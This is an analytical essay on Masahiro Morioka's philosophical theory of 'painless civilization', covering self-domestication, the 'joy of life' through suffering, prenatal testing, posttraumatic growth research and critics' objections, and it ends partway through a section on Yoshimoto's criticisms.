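# Masahiro Morioka's "Painless Civilization": does removing pain remove the joy of life?

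## What is a painless civilization, and where did the idea come from?

"Painless civilization" (*mutsū bunmei* in Japanese) is the philosopher Masahiro Morioka's name for a society where systems that prevent suffering and supply comfort are everywhere, causing people to lose a kind of joy that gives life meaning. Morioka set out the idea in his 2003 book *Mutsū bunmei ron*. He thinks no country has reached this state yet, but rich countries are heading for it.

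Morioka thought of the phrase "painless civilization" while listening to a nurse talk about her job, as he recounts in *Painless Civilization 1* (2021), the English translation of the book's first chapter. She worked in intensive care at one of Japan's biggest hospitals, where she looked after an elderly woman with brain damage. The woman lay on a drip in a temperature-controlled room. She had no lucid awareness, seemed content, and would probably never wake. While washing her and turning her over, the nurse began to wonder what she was doing. She told Morioka that perhaps this was "the form of human existence modern civilization is trying to create". Morioka then asked whether people who seem to work hard and enjoy themselves are also asleep somewhere deep down, in cities that serve as their intensive care units.

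Morioka (2023) lists three other origins of the theory in *Painless Civilization and the Fate of Humanity*. First, he observed that people absorbed in gambling, alcohol or self-injury often feel strong pleasure while sensing that this is not what they really want. Second, more pleasure and less pain had not brought him fulfilment in his own life, and he found it odd that many people disagreed. Third, while studying environmental ethics in the 1980s, he noticed that books blaming global capitalism for the environmental crisis had become bestsellers, so criticizing capitalism was itself profitable.

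### The author and the book

Morioka, born in Kochi Prefecture in 1958, studied the later Wittgenstein at the University of Tokyo and became one of Japan's first specialists in bioethics. According to the *Profile of Masahiro Morioka* on his website, he has taught at Waseda University since 2015. In *Pleasure, Suffering, and Painless Civilization* (Morioka, Şen and Tacar, 2022), an interview with two of his Turkish readers, he explains that work on brain death, organ transplants and disability led him to the book by convincing him that he had to examine scientific civilization as a whole. He calls his method "life studies", meaning that philosophers may not stand apart from what they investigate. The book therefore combines social theory with confession, and Morioka says he suffers from the condition he attacks. He accepts one critic's description of the result as a mixture of systems theory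 and existentialism.

Six chapters of *Painless Civilization* appeared in the magazine *Bukkyō* ("Buddhism") between 1998 and 2000. Morioka completely rewrote them for the 2003 book and added two more. He calls the 2003 text definitive in *無痛文明論・雑誌連載版*, a later reissue of the magazine version. The whole book has been translated into Korean and the first three chapters into Turkish, and a Chinese translation is in progress. In English, Chapter 1 came out in August 2021 and Chapters 2 and 3 in January 2023. As of January 2026, the Tokyo Philosophy Project's *Publications* page listed no third English volume.

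The work of translation delayed the English edition, but Morioka also held it back for a long time because he was not satisfied with the ending of Chapter 8. He has been planning a long ninth chapter to conclude the argument. He wrote the existing eight in his forties, which he now calls an immature age for a philosopher.

### Self-domestication

Morioka thought the patient in intensive care most resembled a chicken in a factory farm, which eats and sleeps in a cage while its keepers control the light and a conveyor belt brings the feed. The comparison led him to the theory of "self-domestication", a term the German anthropologist Egon von Eickstedt coined in the 1930s for the idea that human beings turn themselves into something like livestock by living in artificial surroundings. Von Eickstedt's evidence was that human bodies seemed to be changing in the same ways as the bodies of domesticated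 animals. The Japanese scholar Hideo Obara developed the theory further, and Morioka takes six features of domestication from Obara and adds two of his own.

Several of them apply readily to people. Livestock live in an environment that humans have built and control, and so does an office worker who commutes by train to an air-conditioned building. Livestock don't need to look for food, and neither does a city dweller with money and a supermarket nearby. Keepers control their animals' breeding, and fertility clinics adopted techniques such as artificial insemination from farms. Morioka's additions include "voluntary subordination". An animal that receives food learns to obey and stops trying to escape, and he sees the same relationship between people and the systems that keep them comfortable. His example is environmental policy, where the only remedies offered are those that don't interfere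 with economic growth.

In *The Concept of Painless Civilization and the Philosophy of Biological Evolution*, Morioka (2022) cuts the list of features to seven, dropping change in body shape, which was von Eickstedt's original evidence. This hardly weakens the theory, because Morioka never relied on anatomy. He criticizes Obara for stopping at the resemblance between people and penned animals.

Morioka distinguishes managing from domesticating. Managing something means keeping it running within limits set in advance. He sees the essence of domestication as "depriving" a creature of a life lived for its own sake. A pig or a hen, for example, might like to run, breathe fresh air and spend its day looking for food, but its keeper uses its life for other ends, such as meat or skin.

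In the human case, though, keeper and animal are the same person, so Morioka has to explain who takes what from whom. He answers that the "desire of the body" takes away the "joy of life", an unforeseen joy that comes when suffering breaks up a settled self and a new one emerges. The livestock comparison can't support this answer, so his argument depends on a claim about human motives and on whether this joy is as valuable as he thinks.

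### The desire of the body

The wishes that make up the desire of the body are ordinary ones. People want little pain and much comfort, a life that goes to plan, and more time for hobbies than for chores. They welcomed the automatic washing machine and the bullet train for these reasons. Morioka sorts the wishes into five aspects of a single desire:

1. seeking pleasure and avoiding pain;
2. maintaining the current state of affairs and planning for stability;
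3. expanding whenever there is an opening;
4. sacrificing other people, so long as the harm does not seem serious;
5. controlling the course of one's life, other living things and nature.

The magazine version had only the first three, although pushing others aside and the urge to control already figured in Morioka's discussion there.

The five are connected by the "framework", the settled identity, habits and expectations that a person tries to protect. Someone driven by the desire of the body acquires more and more while keeping the framework unchanged, and shoves anyone they run into instead of talking to them. Morioka quotes Keishi Saeki, a writer on capitalism who describes desire as a drive to expand without limit. He objects that this drive is only part of what moves modern people, and that they also want to hold on to what they have.

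Morioka bases his concept of "the body" on the way hands pull back from hot things, immune systems reject foreign matter, and growing bodies absorb nutrients. He knows that people also speak of the body's wisdom, and that bodily experience can shake a person out of a fixed way of living, but he calls those powers "life". This keeps his two terms distinct. It also means that nothing good the body does can count against his account of "the body", because he has already classed it as "life".

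Morioka admits that his 2003 book did not explain why this desire is so strong. In his 2022 paper, he offers a hypothesis that starts from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who read the history of life as a growth in freedom that began with the first cell. Morioka reads the same history as the gradual formation of the desire of the body. About four billion years ago, primitive cells began to keep their form by exchanging matter through a membrane, which corresponds to the second aspect on the list. Cell division corresponds to the third. The fourth goes back to single-celled organisms that ate one another, and Morioka cites 2019 images from the University of Tsukuba of one cell without a nucleus consuming another. Pleasure and pain arrived with animals, which must want distant food and chase it. The fifth aspect, control, appeared only with human beings.

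Morioka backs away from two claims in the paper. He grants that a cell cannot have desires, so strictly speaking only humans have the desire of the body, and other organisms merely show characteristics that correspond to four of its aspects. He also suggests at first that a painless civilization began with life itself, but later calls this incorrect. He now thinks it began when people learned flood control, farming and stockbreeding. In the book, he had seen some truth both in calling it a creation of the twentieth century and in tracing it back to the Stone Age.

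Morioka nevertheless concludes that resisting a painless civilization means struggling against four billion years of evolution, which is hard to defend after his first concession. The same description fits a cell that maintains its membrane and an employee who dares not leave a secure job, but that doesn't show that one causes the other. The only link he supplies is that human bodies consist of cells with these tendencies, which he says may influence behaviour. It is plausible that people avoid pain because they are animals, and that explanation doesn't depend on claims about bacteria.

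### What Morioka criticizes, and what he leaves alone

"Pain" in this theory includes emotional suffering, and only the person who feels it has the authority to define it. In an interview with the Asahi newspaper, *The Cruelty of Living in a Painless Civilization* (2022), Morioka said he preferred the word to "suffering" or "discomfort", perhaps because people can reinterpret those two but cannot choose whether to feel pain.

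Morioka criticizes people who no longer have to struggle for survival but still go on making everything around them painless. They run from any pain above a certain intensity, leave difficult tasks to others, and remove possible causes of future suffering before they meet them. He equally criticizes the social systems that encourage all this. He does not criticize taking away the pain of someone with terminal cancer, a case he raises himself. Nor does he criticize ancient peoples who managed rivers to survive, poor people who must manage their lives strictly to get by, or people worn out by illness or by caring for a relative.

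Yet Morioka refuses to turn these exemptions into a rule. He says some pain elimination "clearly must be criticized", but he won't say whether the rest must be criticized or need not be. He predicts that once a class of innocent pain relief exists, people will deceive themselves by finding clever reasons to put one comfort after another into it. So he sets himself the task of asking, in each case, whether opposition is truly unnecessary.

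This rule is reasonable as a discipline for one person, but it is close to useless as a standard for a hospital or a health ministry, since nobody could learn from it in advance which treatments are above objection. Morioka has also loosened it. In 2003 he declined to name a class of exempt treatments, but he has since come very close to naming one. The 2022 paper on evolution states that sparing people unbearable suffering, such as the pain of terminal cancer, is good and "not the problem". In an interview with Rizzacasa d'Orsogna (2025), *Masahiro Morioka, the Philosopher and the Secret of the "Small Happiness"*, he again excludes unbearable physical pain and the suffering of the terminally ill from his criticism, and says the problem is an "obsessive pursuit" of painlessness.

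People sometimes ask Morioka why he writes about those who live pleasantly when so many live in misery. He told the Asahi that for people in poverty, getting rid of that suffering comes first, and that in this sense the painless civilization is "fundamentally a problem for the affluent". He also credits it with some social improvement, because it works to remove poverty. But in the 2023 chapter, he suggests that the poor and the suffering, once they escape, would also want comfort and stability, secured by technology and medicine. If so, he argues, they will in time face the same loss of meaning, so the problem potentially belongs to everyone.

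The reply depends on the disputed claim that comfort takes away the joy of life, and it doesn't address the objector's order of priorities. Morioka's 2003 chapter contains a better answer, although he does not present it as one. He claims that people who have made their own lives painless are the least able to sense the suffering of others, and that they crush others without noticing. If he is right, the poor have reason to worry about the comfort of the rich long before they share it. But he gives no evidence for this claim beyond his description of such people.

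### Related works

Morioka does not claim to be the first to see the trend. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a state that uses reproductive technology to select people before birth, then gives them youth and pleasure and takes away their ability to criticize. Rulers planned Huxley's world, but Morioka insists that people built the painless civilization themselves, out of their own desires, with no rulers planning it.

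Max Horkheimer, a founder of the Frankfurt School of social criticism, developed the idea of instrumental reason, which is reason used as a tool for dominating nature and human beings. Morioka's version is "controlling reason", the faculty that produces the knowledge and technology for keeping things within a preconceived framework. Horkheimer and his colleague Theodor Adorno held that people who used reason in this way lost sight of the purpose of life. Morioka agrees, and adds that controlling reason serves the desire of the body. He describes *The Palliative Society*, by the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, as a post-modern treatment of the same theme, and points out that it appeared after his own book.

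The nearest predecessor is a short Japanese essay from 1985, Shōzō Fujita's "Totalitarianism Toward 'Comfort'". It describes people who are no longer satisfied with avoiding particular discomforts and want to abolish whatever might cause them. They fear unpleasant things but avoid admitting it, and they have lost the feeling of joy. Morioka thinks Fujita understood very well what was happening, but the two mean different things by joy. Fujita means the delight of patiently overcoming oneself step by step, and he wants to bring it back. By Morioka's definitions this is closer to a sense of achievement, which a person can have without changing. A painless civilization even encourages people to endure hardship now for the sake of later success. The joy Morioka has in mind cannot be a goal of that kind, because people do not foresee it and have to change before it comes.

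## Why would removing pain take away the joy of life?

Morioka thinks that people feel the "joy of life" only if they suffer and then stop running from their suffering. He also thinks that nobody who has felt this joy wants to go back to the way they were.

Morioka's fullest example is someone who stays in a job for the income and stability. Keeping the job makes this person anxious and frustrated, so they take on more work, drink, have affairs or hurt themselves. The distress goes away for a while and then returns. One day they resign, or lose the job against their will. They had believed this would be the end of them, and at first they do feel crushing despair. But after some time, a self they knew nothing about emerges, a world they had not imagined opens up, and the joy they feel then is the joy of life.

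If the same person had found an identical job within a week, that would have removed the cause of their suffering without changing their framework. On Morioka's definition, they would have felt only security and relief.

### What the joy of life is not

Morioka objects to Fujita that an achievement can leave a person unchanged. A climber who trains for years and reaches the summit, for example, may be overjoyed but still be the same person who set out. Morioka also excludes self-improvement, including meditation, that enlarges the self without replacing its framework. He warns readers not to read into his theory the New Age idea that changing yourself will change the world.

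Cults are a harder case, because they do break people down and rebuild them. Morioka answers that someone outside directs the process and then supplies the convert with new values, so the convert feels relief rather than the joy of life, which has to come from a force inside the person. But this distinguishes the two by their causes, and a convert can't feel that difference. They too would say that they had been reborn and never wanted to go back. So no one can tell from the feeling alone whether they have had the joy of life.

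One of Morioka's examples doesn't clearly fit his definition of the joy of life. A smoker who for some reason can't smoke goes through withdrawal, doubts that they can live without cigarettes, and feels an indescribable joy when they succeed in stopping. If the smoker set out to stop, this joy is hard to distinguish from the joy of achieving a goal.

The joy of life can't be a goal because a person needs some idea of what they are looking for, and that idea belongs to the self they already have. If they find it, their framework has worked and they have no reason to give it up. They can decide to stop running from suffering, and Morioka thinks they must, but they can't use this as a technique for obtaining the joy. Morioka is therefore not advising people to suffer more, since someone who gave up a good job in order to be reborn would still be carrying out a plan made by their existing self.

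### The argument in premises

Morioka's argument has three premises:

1. The joy of life comes only through suffering that a person did not seek and that breaks up their framework.
2. A painless civilization removes such suffering in advance, and so prevents joy that people would otherwise have had.
3. A meaningful life needs the joy of life.

If all three are true, a painless civilization takes away something that a meaningful life needs.

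The joy of life comes only through suffering because Morioka defines it that way. If someone became a new and happier person by falling in love, without any suffering, he would have to call their joy something else. But the definition can't guarantee that the joy exists, or that suffering often leads to it.

The claim about prevention is empirical. Morioka calls this advance removal "preventive pain elimination", and he applies the term to cancer screening, security cameras, flood control and even preventive war. He doesn't object to each of these individually. In his 2023 summary of the theory, he says the problem is their accumulation, because people surrounded by such devices lose the chance to meet anything that could change them. Yet a great deal of suffering still occurs. His examples of grave suffering in the same text are losing a loved one, becoming disabled in a traffic accident,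 going bankrupt and having a child who commits a serious crime, all of which still happen in rich countries. To support the premise, he would need to show that such events have become rarer and that the ones people prevented would have led to joy.

Morioka merely asserts that a meaningful life needs this joy. He calls it "indispensable" on the grounds that people are not robots that keep the same framework all their lives. But education, friendship and age also change people's frameworks, often without much suffering, so the difference between people and robots doesn't show that this joy is necessary. He adds that without it "many of us" feel suffocated, which allows that some people don't. Someone who kept roughly the same outlook for eighty years, raised children and did work they valued would still seem to have had a meaningful life.

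### Prenatal selection

Morioka's most detailed example of preventive pain elimination is the testing of fetuses and embryos. In *Painless Civilization 2*, Morioka (2023) considers parents who learn from amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, that their child will have a severe disability. The test takes place at around fifteen weeks, when the woman has already had morning sickness and seen the fetus moving on an ultrasound screen.

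The parents will suffer whatever they decide. If they have the disabled child, they lose the life they had planned. If they choose abortion, they have to see themselves as people who can love a child only on certain conditions, and they had thought better of themselves. Morioka accepts that some parents can't afford to raise a disabled child, and he wants society to help enough that the burden would be about the same as with any other child. But he believes many people would still refuse to have a disabled child in a perfect welfare state, because they can't bear that they of all people should be the parents of such a child.

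Earlier testing makes the choice easier. If doctors can find a disability from a sample of the mother's blood, she can have an abortion while she is barely aware of the fetus. If a clinic tests embryos in the laboratory and transfers only those without a disability, she needs no abortion. She can compare the discarded embryos to the many fertilized eggs that naturally fail to implant. The dilemma is then gone, and the parents never have to ask themselves what sort of people they are. Morioka objects mainly to their losing an occasion to become different people, rather than to their being spared suffering.

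In *Painless Civilization and Fundamental Sense of Security*, Morioka (2005) gives an example of what he thinks people lose when pain is removed. A man wanted a cute, healthy baby, but his child was born severely disabled. His plans for his life collapsed and he despaired. After some years of looking after the child, he noticed that the despair had gone, although the work was still a burden. He did not want to return to his life before the birth. Morioka argues that with better screening, the man would have had a healthy baby and missed this experience.

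Morioka heard the story from a friend of the father, and it concerns one parent for whom things turned out well. It also isn't a reason for anyone to decline a test, because parents who had a disabled child in order to transform themselves would be using the child. Morioka himself criticizes people who help others in order to find their true selves.

His other objection concerns the children. He imagines a society where almost everyone has passed a test before birth and knows it. Disabled people already alive receive generous help, so critics can no longer object that testing leads to discrimination against them. Even so, the people who passed would suspect that nobody really loved them, because their parents had welcomed them for meeting the conditions and would have welcomed any other embryo that met them. Having never received unconditional love, they would find it hard to give, and they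 would test their own embryos too.

They would lack a "fundamental sense of security", which Morioka defines as the trust that the world would have welcomed me even if I had been unintelligent, ugly or disabled, and will go on welcoming me if I fail or grow old. He credits the thought to Japanese activists with cerebral palsy, who in 1972 began campaigning against a government proposal to add a clause on selective abortion to the Eugenic Protection Law. The activists also argued that testing takes away disabled people's power to affirm themselves, because they live among people who would have preferred them not to exist. Morioka found a similar concern in *Beyond Therapy*, a 2003 report in which the US President's Council on Bioethics feared that parents would move from "unconditional acceptance to critical scrutiny" of their children.

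Morioka does not call for a ban on abortion, and he writes that the decision must ultimately belong to the woman. In the 2005 paper he says his main concern is where civilization is heading, not policy, though he allows that a way out of painless civilization might include abolishing certain technologies.

Defenders of testing can reply that parents love a child, and that a few cells in a dish are not yet a child whom anyone could love or reject. Suppose a couple put off pregnancy until the woman has recovered from German measles, which can badly damage a fetus. They too are making sure they have a healthy child instead of a disabled one, and the child they have is not the one they would have conceived that month. Few people would conclude that the couple love this child only conditionally. In every planned pregnancy, with or without testing, another child would have done just as well, because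 people who want a baby can't yet want the particular person who will be born.

I find no answer to this

 in Morioka's case against embryo testing, which is where he thinks the loss is greatest. The reply is weaker against abortion at fifteen weeks, when a woman may already feel that someone is there. It also leaves the activists' complaint standing, since that concerns people who are already alive.

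Morioka allows that parents who set conditions at the start may come to love the child unconditionally as they live together, although he insists that the original condition never goes away. He condemns parents who set as many conditions as they like because they expect to accept the child later anyway. But if parents can come to love a child unconditionally after setting conditions, it is much less clear that a society that tests embryos would lose its belief in love. That depends on how children feel when they know their parents selected them, which Morioka only imagines.

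### Why should it feel like joy?

Morioka says the first full-scale criticism of the book came from two young scholars, whom he answered in 2005. One of them, Takahiro Miura, asked why a person whose self has been transformed should feel joy rather than discomfort or something else. If the change is as deep as Morioka says, it also changes the person's standards of what is good, so they have no common measure for comparing their new life with the old one. In the smoker's case, Miura argued, someone who has truly become a non-smoker takes not smoking for granted, so it is unclear why they should be overjoyed about it.

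Morioka considered this the most fundamental of Miura's questions. He had experienced something he could only call joy, but admitted that he had not managed to turn it into a theoretical answer. He felt intuitively that this joy is closely tied to self-affirmation, the sense that "this is fine" and that the past was not better. He suggested that joy may be another name for affirmation.

This would partly answer Miura, because a person can affirm their present life without comparing it with the old one. But it makes the joy less distinctive, since contented people who have never been through a crisis also affirm their lives, as do converts to cults. Morioka would have to distinguish the joy by how the affirmation came about, and then it is no longer obvious why affirmation that comes through suffering should be worth more.

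Miura also doubted that people in a painless civilization could experience the joy of life, and asked why they would give up comfort for something they had never known. Morioka replied that the joy is not so mysterious, and that people can still experience it in the course of a long life, though society has made this less likely. He admitted he could not guarantee that anyone would choose it over comfort.

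### Does suffering change people for the better?

Psychologists call positive change after a highly stressful event "posttraumatic growth". It is not the same as the joy of life, but it is the closest thing anyone has measured. Much of the early research relied on asking people afterwards whether they had changed, and in many surveys more than half said they had. In the research behind *Evidence for a curvilinear relationship between posttraumatic growth and posttrauma depression*, 58% of assault survivors reported at least some positive change six months later, although their average scores were low.

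Such answers depend on people knowing what they were like before. Frazier and colleagues tested this in *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?* (2009). They measured undergraduates twice, two months apart, and 122 reported a traumatic event in between. The growth these students claimed on a standard questionnaire was generally unrelated to the change between the two measurements. Students who believed they had grown also tended to become more distressed over the two months.

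Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019), in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, got the same result for the questionnaire with 64 students. But when the students rated how they had been functioning at the start of the semester, the change implied by their ratings matched the measured change. So people can notice that they have changed, but they seem to go wrong when asked how far a trauma has improved them.

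The father's story and Morioka's own experience are both accounts given after the fact. Someone who says they feel joy is probably right, but they may be wrong that they have become a new person or that suffering was the cause. Morioka insists that the joy of life is not a rationalization to console oneself after a failure, but Frazier's results suggest that people may find it hard to tell the two apart in their own case.

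Studies that measure people before and after adversity find that a minority of them grow. Bonner, Hankin and colleagues (2025) cite three such studies in *Growth following adversity is rare*. One classified 11% of its sample as having lasting growth. Another found that 6–19% of people became more secure in their close relationships after events such as illness or losing a job. The third, Frazier's, found growth in 5–25% of people, depending on what the researchers measured.

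Bonner and colleagues followed 682 American children and adolescents for three years. Raters who did not know the children's identities scored how much stress each had faced, and the children and their parents reported on the children's self-control and emotional stability. Children who had faced more adversity at the start improved as much as the others. Those whose adversity increased tended to do worse, though a small group still improved.

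Growth doesn't seem to require suffering either. Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2018) combined 122 longitudinal studies with 98,436 participants and found gains in self-esteem, relationships and mastery after good events as well as bad ones.

These findings don't refute Morioka, who claims only that the joy "sometimes" follows grave suffering. Two months may also be too short, since the father needed years. And the researchers were looking for different qualities. One item in Bonner's measure of self-control is "I can stick with my plans and goals", which is close to what Morioka thinks people have to give up, so someone reborn in his sense might score worse on it.

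The findings do matter for judging what people lose when disasters are prevented. If lasting growth is a reasonable measure of the joy of life, and about one person in ten achieves it, then preventing a hundred disasters deprives about ten people of that joy. It also spares about ninety people suffering that would not have led to lasting growth. The employee, the smoker and the father all end up better off, but most people in their position might not. Morioka would have to show that the joy is valuable enough to outweigh the suffering of the rest.

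It is also unclear whether the joy of life requires suffering itself or only the events that usually cause it. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic mutation, feels almost no pain or anxiety, but she can still fall ill or lose people she loves. If such an event had overturned her framework and left her glad of the change, then anguish would not be necessary, and doctors could relieve it without taking the joy away.

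Her good spirits alone are weak evidence for or against Morioka's theory. He expects people who have lost the joy of life to feel a vague unease, so a calm and cheerful person who hardly suffers looks like a counterexample. But he also predicts that the unease will disappear once people are completely anaesthetized, so he could count her calm as evidence for his theory.

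## Why is a painless civilization hard to leave, and what does Morioka propose?

Morioka thinks very few people who feel the vague unease he describes will start living differently, though they presumably could. They have learned several ways of keeping suffering at a distance, and much of what looks like a way out of painless civilization leads back into it.

### Four ways of dealing with suffering

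The simplest way to eliminate pain is to remove its cause, which Morioka calls "eradicating existence". In his examples, a family that finds an old person a burden could secretly kill them, or send them to a nursing home in the countryside where nobody has to see them. He also mentions homeless people who vanished from the centre of Tokyo because someone had moved them elsewhere. Preventive pain elimination, such as embryo testing, also eradicates existence in this sense.

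The family may still remember what they did, so they learn to forget it and go out with their friends. Morioka calls this "blindfolding". People can even fail to see what is in front of them. Morioka once described a man who threw a cigarette butt into the gutter while explaining how to solve global environmental problems, and who didn't notice the contradiction. In the most sophisticated form of blindfolding, a person tries one remedy after another but always misses the one that would be painful.

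A third way is to watch suffering with detachment, or "detoxify" it. For example, an onlooker who sees someone drop dead merely notes that the person has just died. Morioka compares this to a doctor calmly examining a patient in convulsions.

Finally, people help others for their own benefit, either to find meaning in life or to confirm that they are the sort of person who knows love. Morioka calls this "pre-established harmony". He doesn't doubt their good intentions, but he regrets the absence of people who can't help being drawn into someone else's suffering, even though it may wreck their own lives.

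The doctor is a poor example, because a patient in convulsions needs someone calm. A hungry person gets fed whatever the helper's motives are. The family who send a relative away may be worn out by caring for them, and Morioka says he does not criticize people in that position. He looks at all four cases mainly from the perspective of the person avoiding suffering. But killing an old relative is wrong because of what it does to the relative, and the killer's lost chance of becoming a new person hardly matters by comparison.

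Yasunobu Nozaki (2013) makes a similar criticism in *「他者論」再考* ("The Theory of the Other Reconsidered"). Of the five aspects of the desire of the body, he thinks only the readiness to sacrifice others deserves outright criticism, while his judgment of the rest depends on the circumstances. Morioka had written in 2001 that reinforcing a hillside to keep it from collapsing onto a house extends the thinking behind selective abortion. Nozaki replies that nobody may sacrifice the householder either, and that society should help make the slope safe. His standard is easier to apply than Morioka's, because a health ministry can find out who suffers for a particular comfort. It also preserves Morioka's most convincing examples, such as the treatment of homeless people in Tokyo.

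### Safe danger and moving stories

A life without any suffering or surprises would soon become boring. Morioka therefore expects a painless civilization to offer both, but in amounts too small to change anyone. For example, visitors to an amusement park get splashed but don't drown. Engineers control a river so that it floods only once in a thousand years, and people then canoe down it for adventure.

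He calls the arrangement a "double-controlled structure". His main example, in the 2023 chapter, is a nature park of the future. Visitors walk through what seems to be untamed wilderness and enjoy feeling that they could die. Nobody does, and few people get hurt, because hidden technology controls the whole area. The managers leave small parts of the park rough so that visitors will pay attention to minor risks and forget about the control. Morioka believes that environmental protection is heading towards a planet-wide park of this kind.

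He therefore doesn't expect a painless civilization to destroy itself through waste. *「人生を生き切ること」と「文明論」との交錯*, by Ryō Yoshimoto (2005), the other young scholar whose criticism Morioka answered that year, examines how the book combines personal life with a theory of civilization. Yoshimoto reports that Morioka predicts rich countries will largely overcome environmental destruction and economic crises and settle into an ecological steady state. Solving those problems would complete the painless civilization.

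Morioka can use the double-controlled structure to answer anyone who points out that people in rich countries run marathons and go on expeditions. This answer works less well for mountaineers, who knowingly accept a risk of death that nobody controls for them.

Morioka also describes "pain elimination devices", which relieve pain and make people forget that they are being controlled. Painkillers and alcohol do this for the body, and psychotherapy and religion can do it for the mind. He considers the mass media, influential ways of talking and the entertainment industry even more important. Films and television dramas show a world full of suffering but end with the message that love and compassion will bring happiness, so viewers conclude that nothing basic needs to change.

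### The painless stream

Morioka uses the image of a swimming pool to explain how private wishes become a social force. A few children start walking in a circle, other people join in, and the water begins to turn. Soon the current is too strong to swim against. Most people lie back and float with their eyes closed. Those who struggle get tired, and some drown beside floaters who don't notice. Everyone who walked or floated helped to make the whirlpool.

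The "painless stream" arises in the same way. One person's wish for a quiet life affects few others, but when millions share it, they build institutions, habits and values around it, and these push each of them further towards comfort than they would have gone alone. To show how deeply the stream influences people, Morioka gives the example of disabled activists who had attacked the view that it would be better if there were no disabled people. When they were about to have children, some hoped that the child would not be disabled.

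Couples do something similar on a small scale. A husband resents the job that supports his wife, and she resents having to look after him like a servant. Each says the other should change, but neither wants that, because each uses the other as an excuse to stay the same. Morioka calls this a "complicit relationship".

Morioka concludes that people have tied themselves up and must "unravel" the ropes, with no separate enemy to overthrow. He also rejects returning to an earlier age when people supposedly lived in harmony with nature and each other.

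This seems fair to a couple who are equally free to leave, but less fair to a wife who can't leave because she has no income. Morioka doesn't discuss unequal power between men and women until his fourth chapter. If the current in the pool comes from what people do together, a shared rule against walking in circles might work better than asking each swimmer to resist, though Morioka puts this remedy last.

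### How criticism gets absorbed

People who resist face pressure from those closest to them. A mother begs her child to come back and be good again, or a teacher says rebellion is fine as long as it causes nobody any trouble. Morioka often writes as if the civilization itself were speaking through these people, but he then corrects himself and says the traps come from desires inside each person.

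His main example of absorption is unconditional love, which means accepting someone even if they completely disrupt your life. Such love therefore threatens any settled framework. Parents, teachers and bosses dismiss it, telling the young that everyone looks after themselves in the end and that growing up means admitting this. At the same time, novels, films and songs celebrate it. Audiences cry over it and enjoy it as fiction, but take for granted that it hardly ever happens. Morioka thinks the praise does as much as the dismissal to stop people from trying to love this way.

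Morioka expects his own book to meet the same fate. Admirers could turn his chapter on love into the beautiful, idealistic story of an unworldly professor. They could also devote themselves to spreading his ideas and never examine their own lives. He warns that his own absorption in writing *Painless Civilization* "is a blindfold" too. In 2023 he said he offered no prescription because it would only become another attractive commodity.

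The danger is real, as Morioka had seen with the bestsellers that attacked capitalism. But people can also act on stories, as when a son who has cried at a film about a dying father calls his own. Morioka gives no evidence that people who enjoy such films love less unconditionally than people who don't, so the popularity of these stories doesn't show that they do harm.

### Addiction, self-injury and therapy

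Morioka argues that addicts would not regret what they do if they wanted only pleasure, so they must also have a drive that opposes the addiction. He calls this drive to go beyond one's present framework the "power of life" or, elsewhere, the "desire of life". He sees addiction as a struggle that this drive keeps losing.

He interprets self-injury in a similar way. In the second chapter, he describes young people whose parents love them only for being good, and who hurt themselves to ask whether their parents would love them regardless. In 2023 Morioka went further, writing that self-injury is "not necessarily an illness to be healed" and calling it "a form of hope". He does not recommend it. He says its energy needs to go in another direction, and he had already written in the 2003 book that attempts to escape this way must fail.

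All this is interpretation, and Morioka offers no clinical evidence for it. Regret has simpler explanations than a hidden desire to become someone new. A man may drink out of habit or to avoid withdrawal, and regret it because he is losing his job and his family.

The clinical objection is more serious. Self-injury can do lasting damage, and people who injure themselves are at higher risk of suicide. Addiction and eating disorders can also be fatal. Someone with any of these problems needs help soon, whatever their distress may mean.

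Morioka is suspicious of that help. He accepts that some therapies can be effective, but says therapists belong to the same civilization as their patients and get them to adapt to it. He makes this charge against counselling for recluses, children who refuse to go to school and people with eating disorders. In the third chapter, he tells readers not to "cure" their illness in the way a painless civilization demands, but adds, "I am not simply declaring an affirmation of illness or insanity." He finds hope only where someone's struggle opens up a new way of living, and he says he does not condone violence.

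These qualifications do little to help a reader who is starving herself and can't tell whether her illness is the hopeful kind. Morioka has a point about counsellors who aim only to get an unhappy child back into a bad school, but that is a reason to find a better counsellor. People often have to recover before they can change their lives.

### The way out

Morioka resists painless civilization because he wants to live his only life fully and without regret. Yoshimoto points out that this reason depends heavily on death. The fear of dying drives people towards comfort, but comfort can't prevent death, so thinking about death can also make them ask whether this is the life they want. Yoshimoto summarizes Morioka's proposal as three steps that people must take in order.

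They begin by dismantling their "deep identity", the self-image that supports a life led by the desire of the body. They do this along a "central axis", Morioka's name for what makes a person who they are. He thinks of it as a passage through which life wells up from inside. People easily mistake an old self-image for their true self, so they can't find the axis once and for all and have to keep rediscovering it from different directions.

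Morioka's account of love shows what dismantling might look like in practice. Two people fall in love on conditions, such as a pretty face or a kind disposition. Later they quarrel, and one asks whether they are really irreplaceable to the other. If the other wonders why the question hurts, they may notice a condition they had set and let it go. Morioka calls this "condition shedding". He warns that the fighting is not love and accepts that some couples will part.

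The second step is to turn the desire of the body into the desire of life. Morioka calls this *tentetsu*, which means switching the points on a railway. Standing in front of a speeding locomotive won't stop it, but switching the points will send it down another track at full speed. The desire of the body already includes an urge to expand, which becomes the desire of life if it carries someone beyond their own framework. For example, a collector who always wants something new might keep her curiosity but give up the collection and let what she discovers change her.

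Morioka doesn't want this to become mere self-denial, so he adds an "idea of predation", which he admits looks like a way for the strong to justify themselves.

The last step is to dismantle society's pain elimination devices, which would otherwise remain however much individuals changed. Morioka calls the people who do this "warriors". They are fighting a "self-healing system" that uses its attackers' energy to repair itself.

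The warriors cannot win, because wanting to win comes from the desire of the body and strengthens the stream they are fighting. If they give in, the stream carries them away. So Morioka expects both sides to go on losing until the struggle stops making sense and society turns into something nobody can foresee. This is more a hope than an argument, because he doesn't explain why repeated defeat would have that effect.

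Morioka's advice to the warriors is also risky. He tells anyone who has reached their central axis to trust their own judgement when it conflicts with society's standards, and people could use this to excuse a good deal of cruelty. He tries to prevent that by saying that nobody can know who the true warriors are, and that each must suspect they may not be fighting at all. But someone who can't know whether they have reached their central axis has no good reason to trust themselves over everyone else.

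### Yoshimoto's criticisms

Yoshimoto finds the book very persuasive about individual lives but much less so about civilization. One of his objections is that if people can describe their true self only as what is *not* their deep identity, it is unclear who the warrior is supposed to be. He considers whether the true self might come into being each time someone resists well, but it would then exist only because of the painless civilization and would already be part of it.

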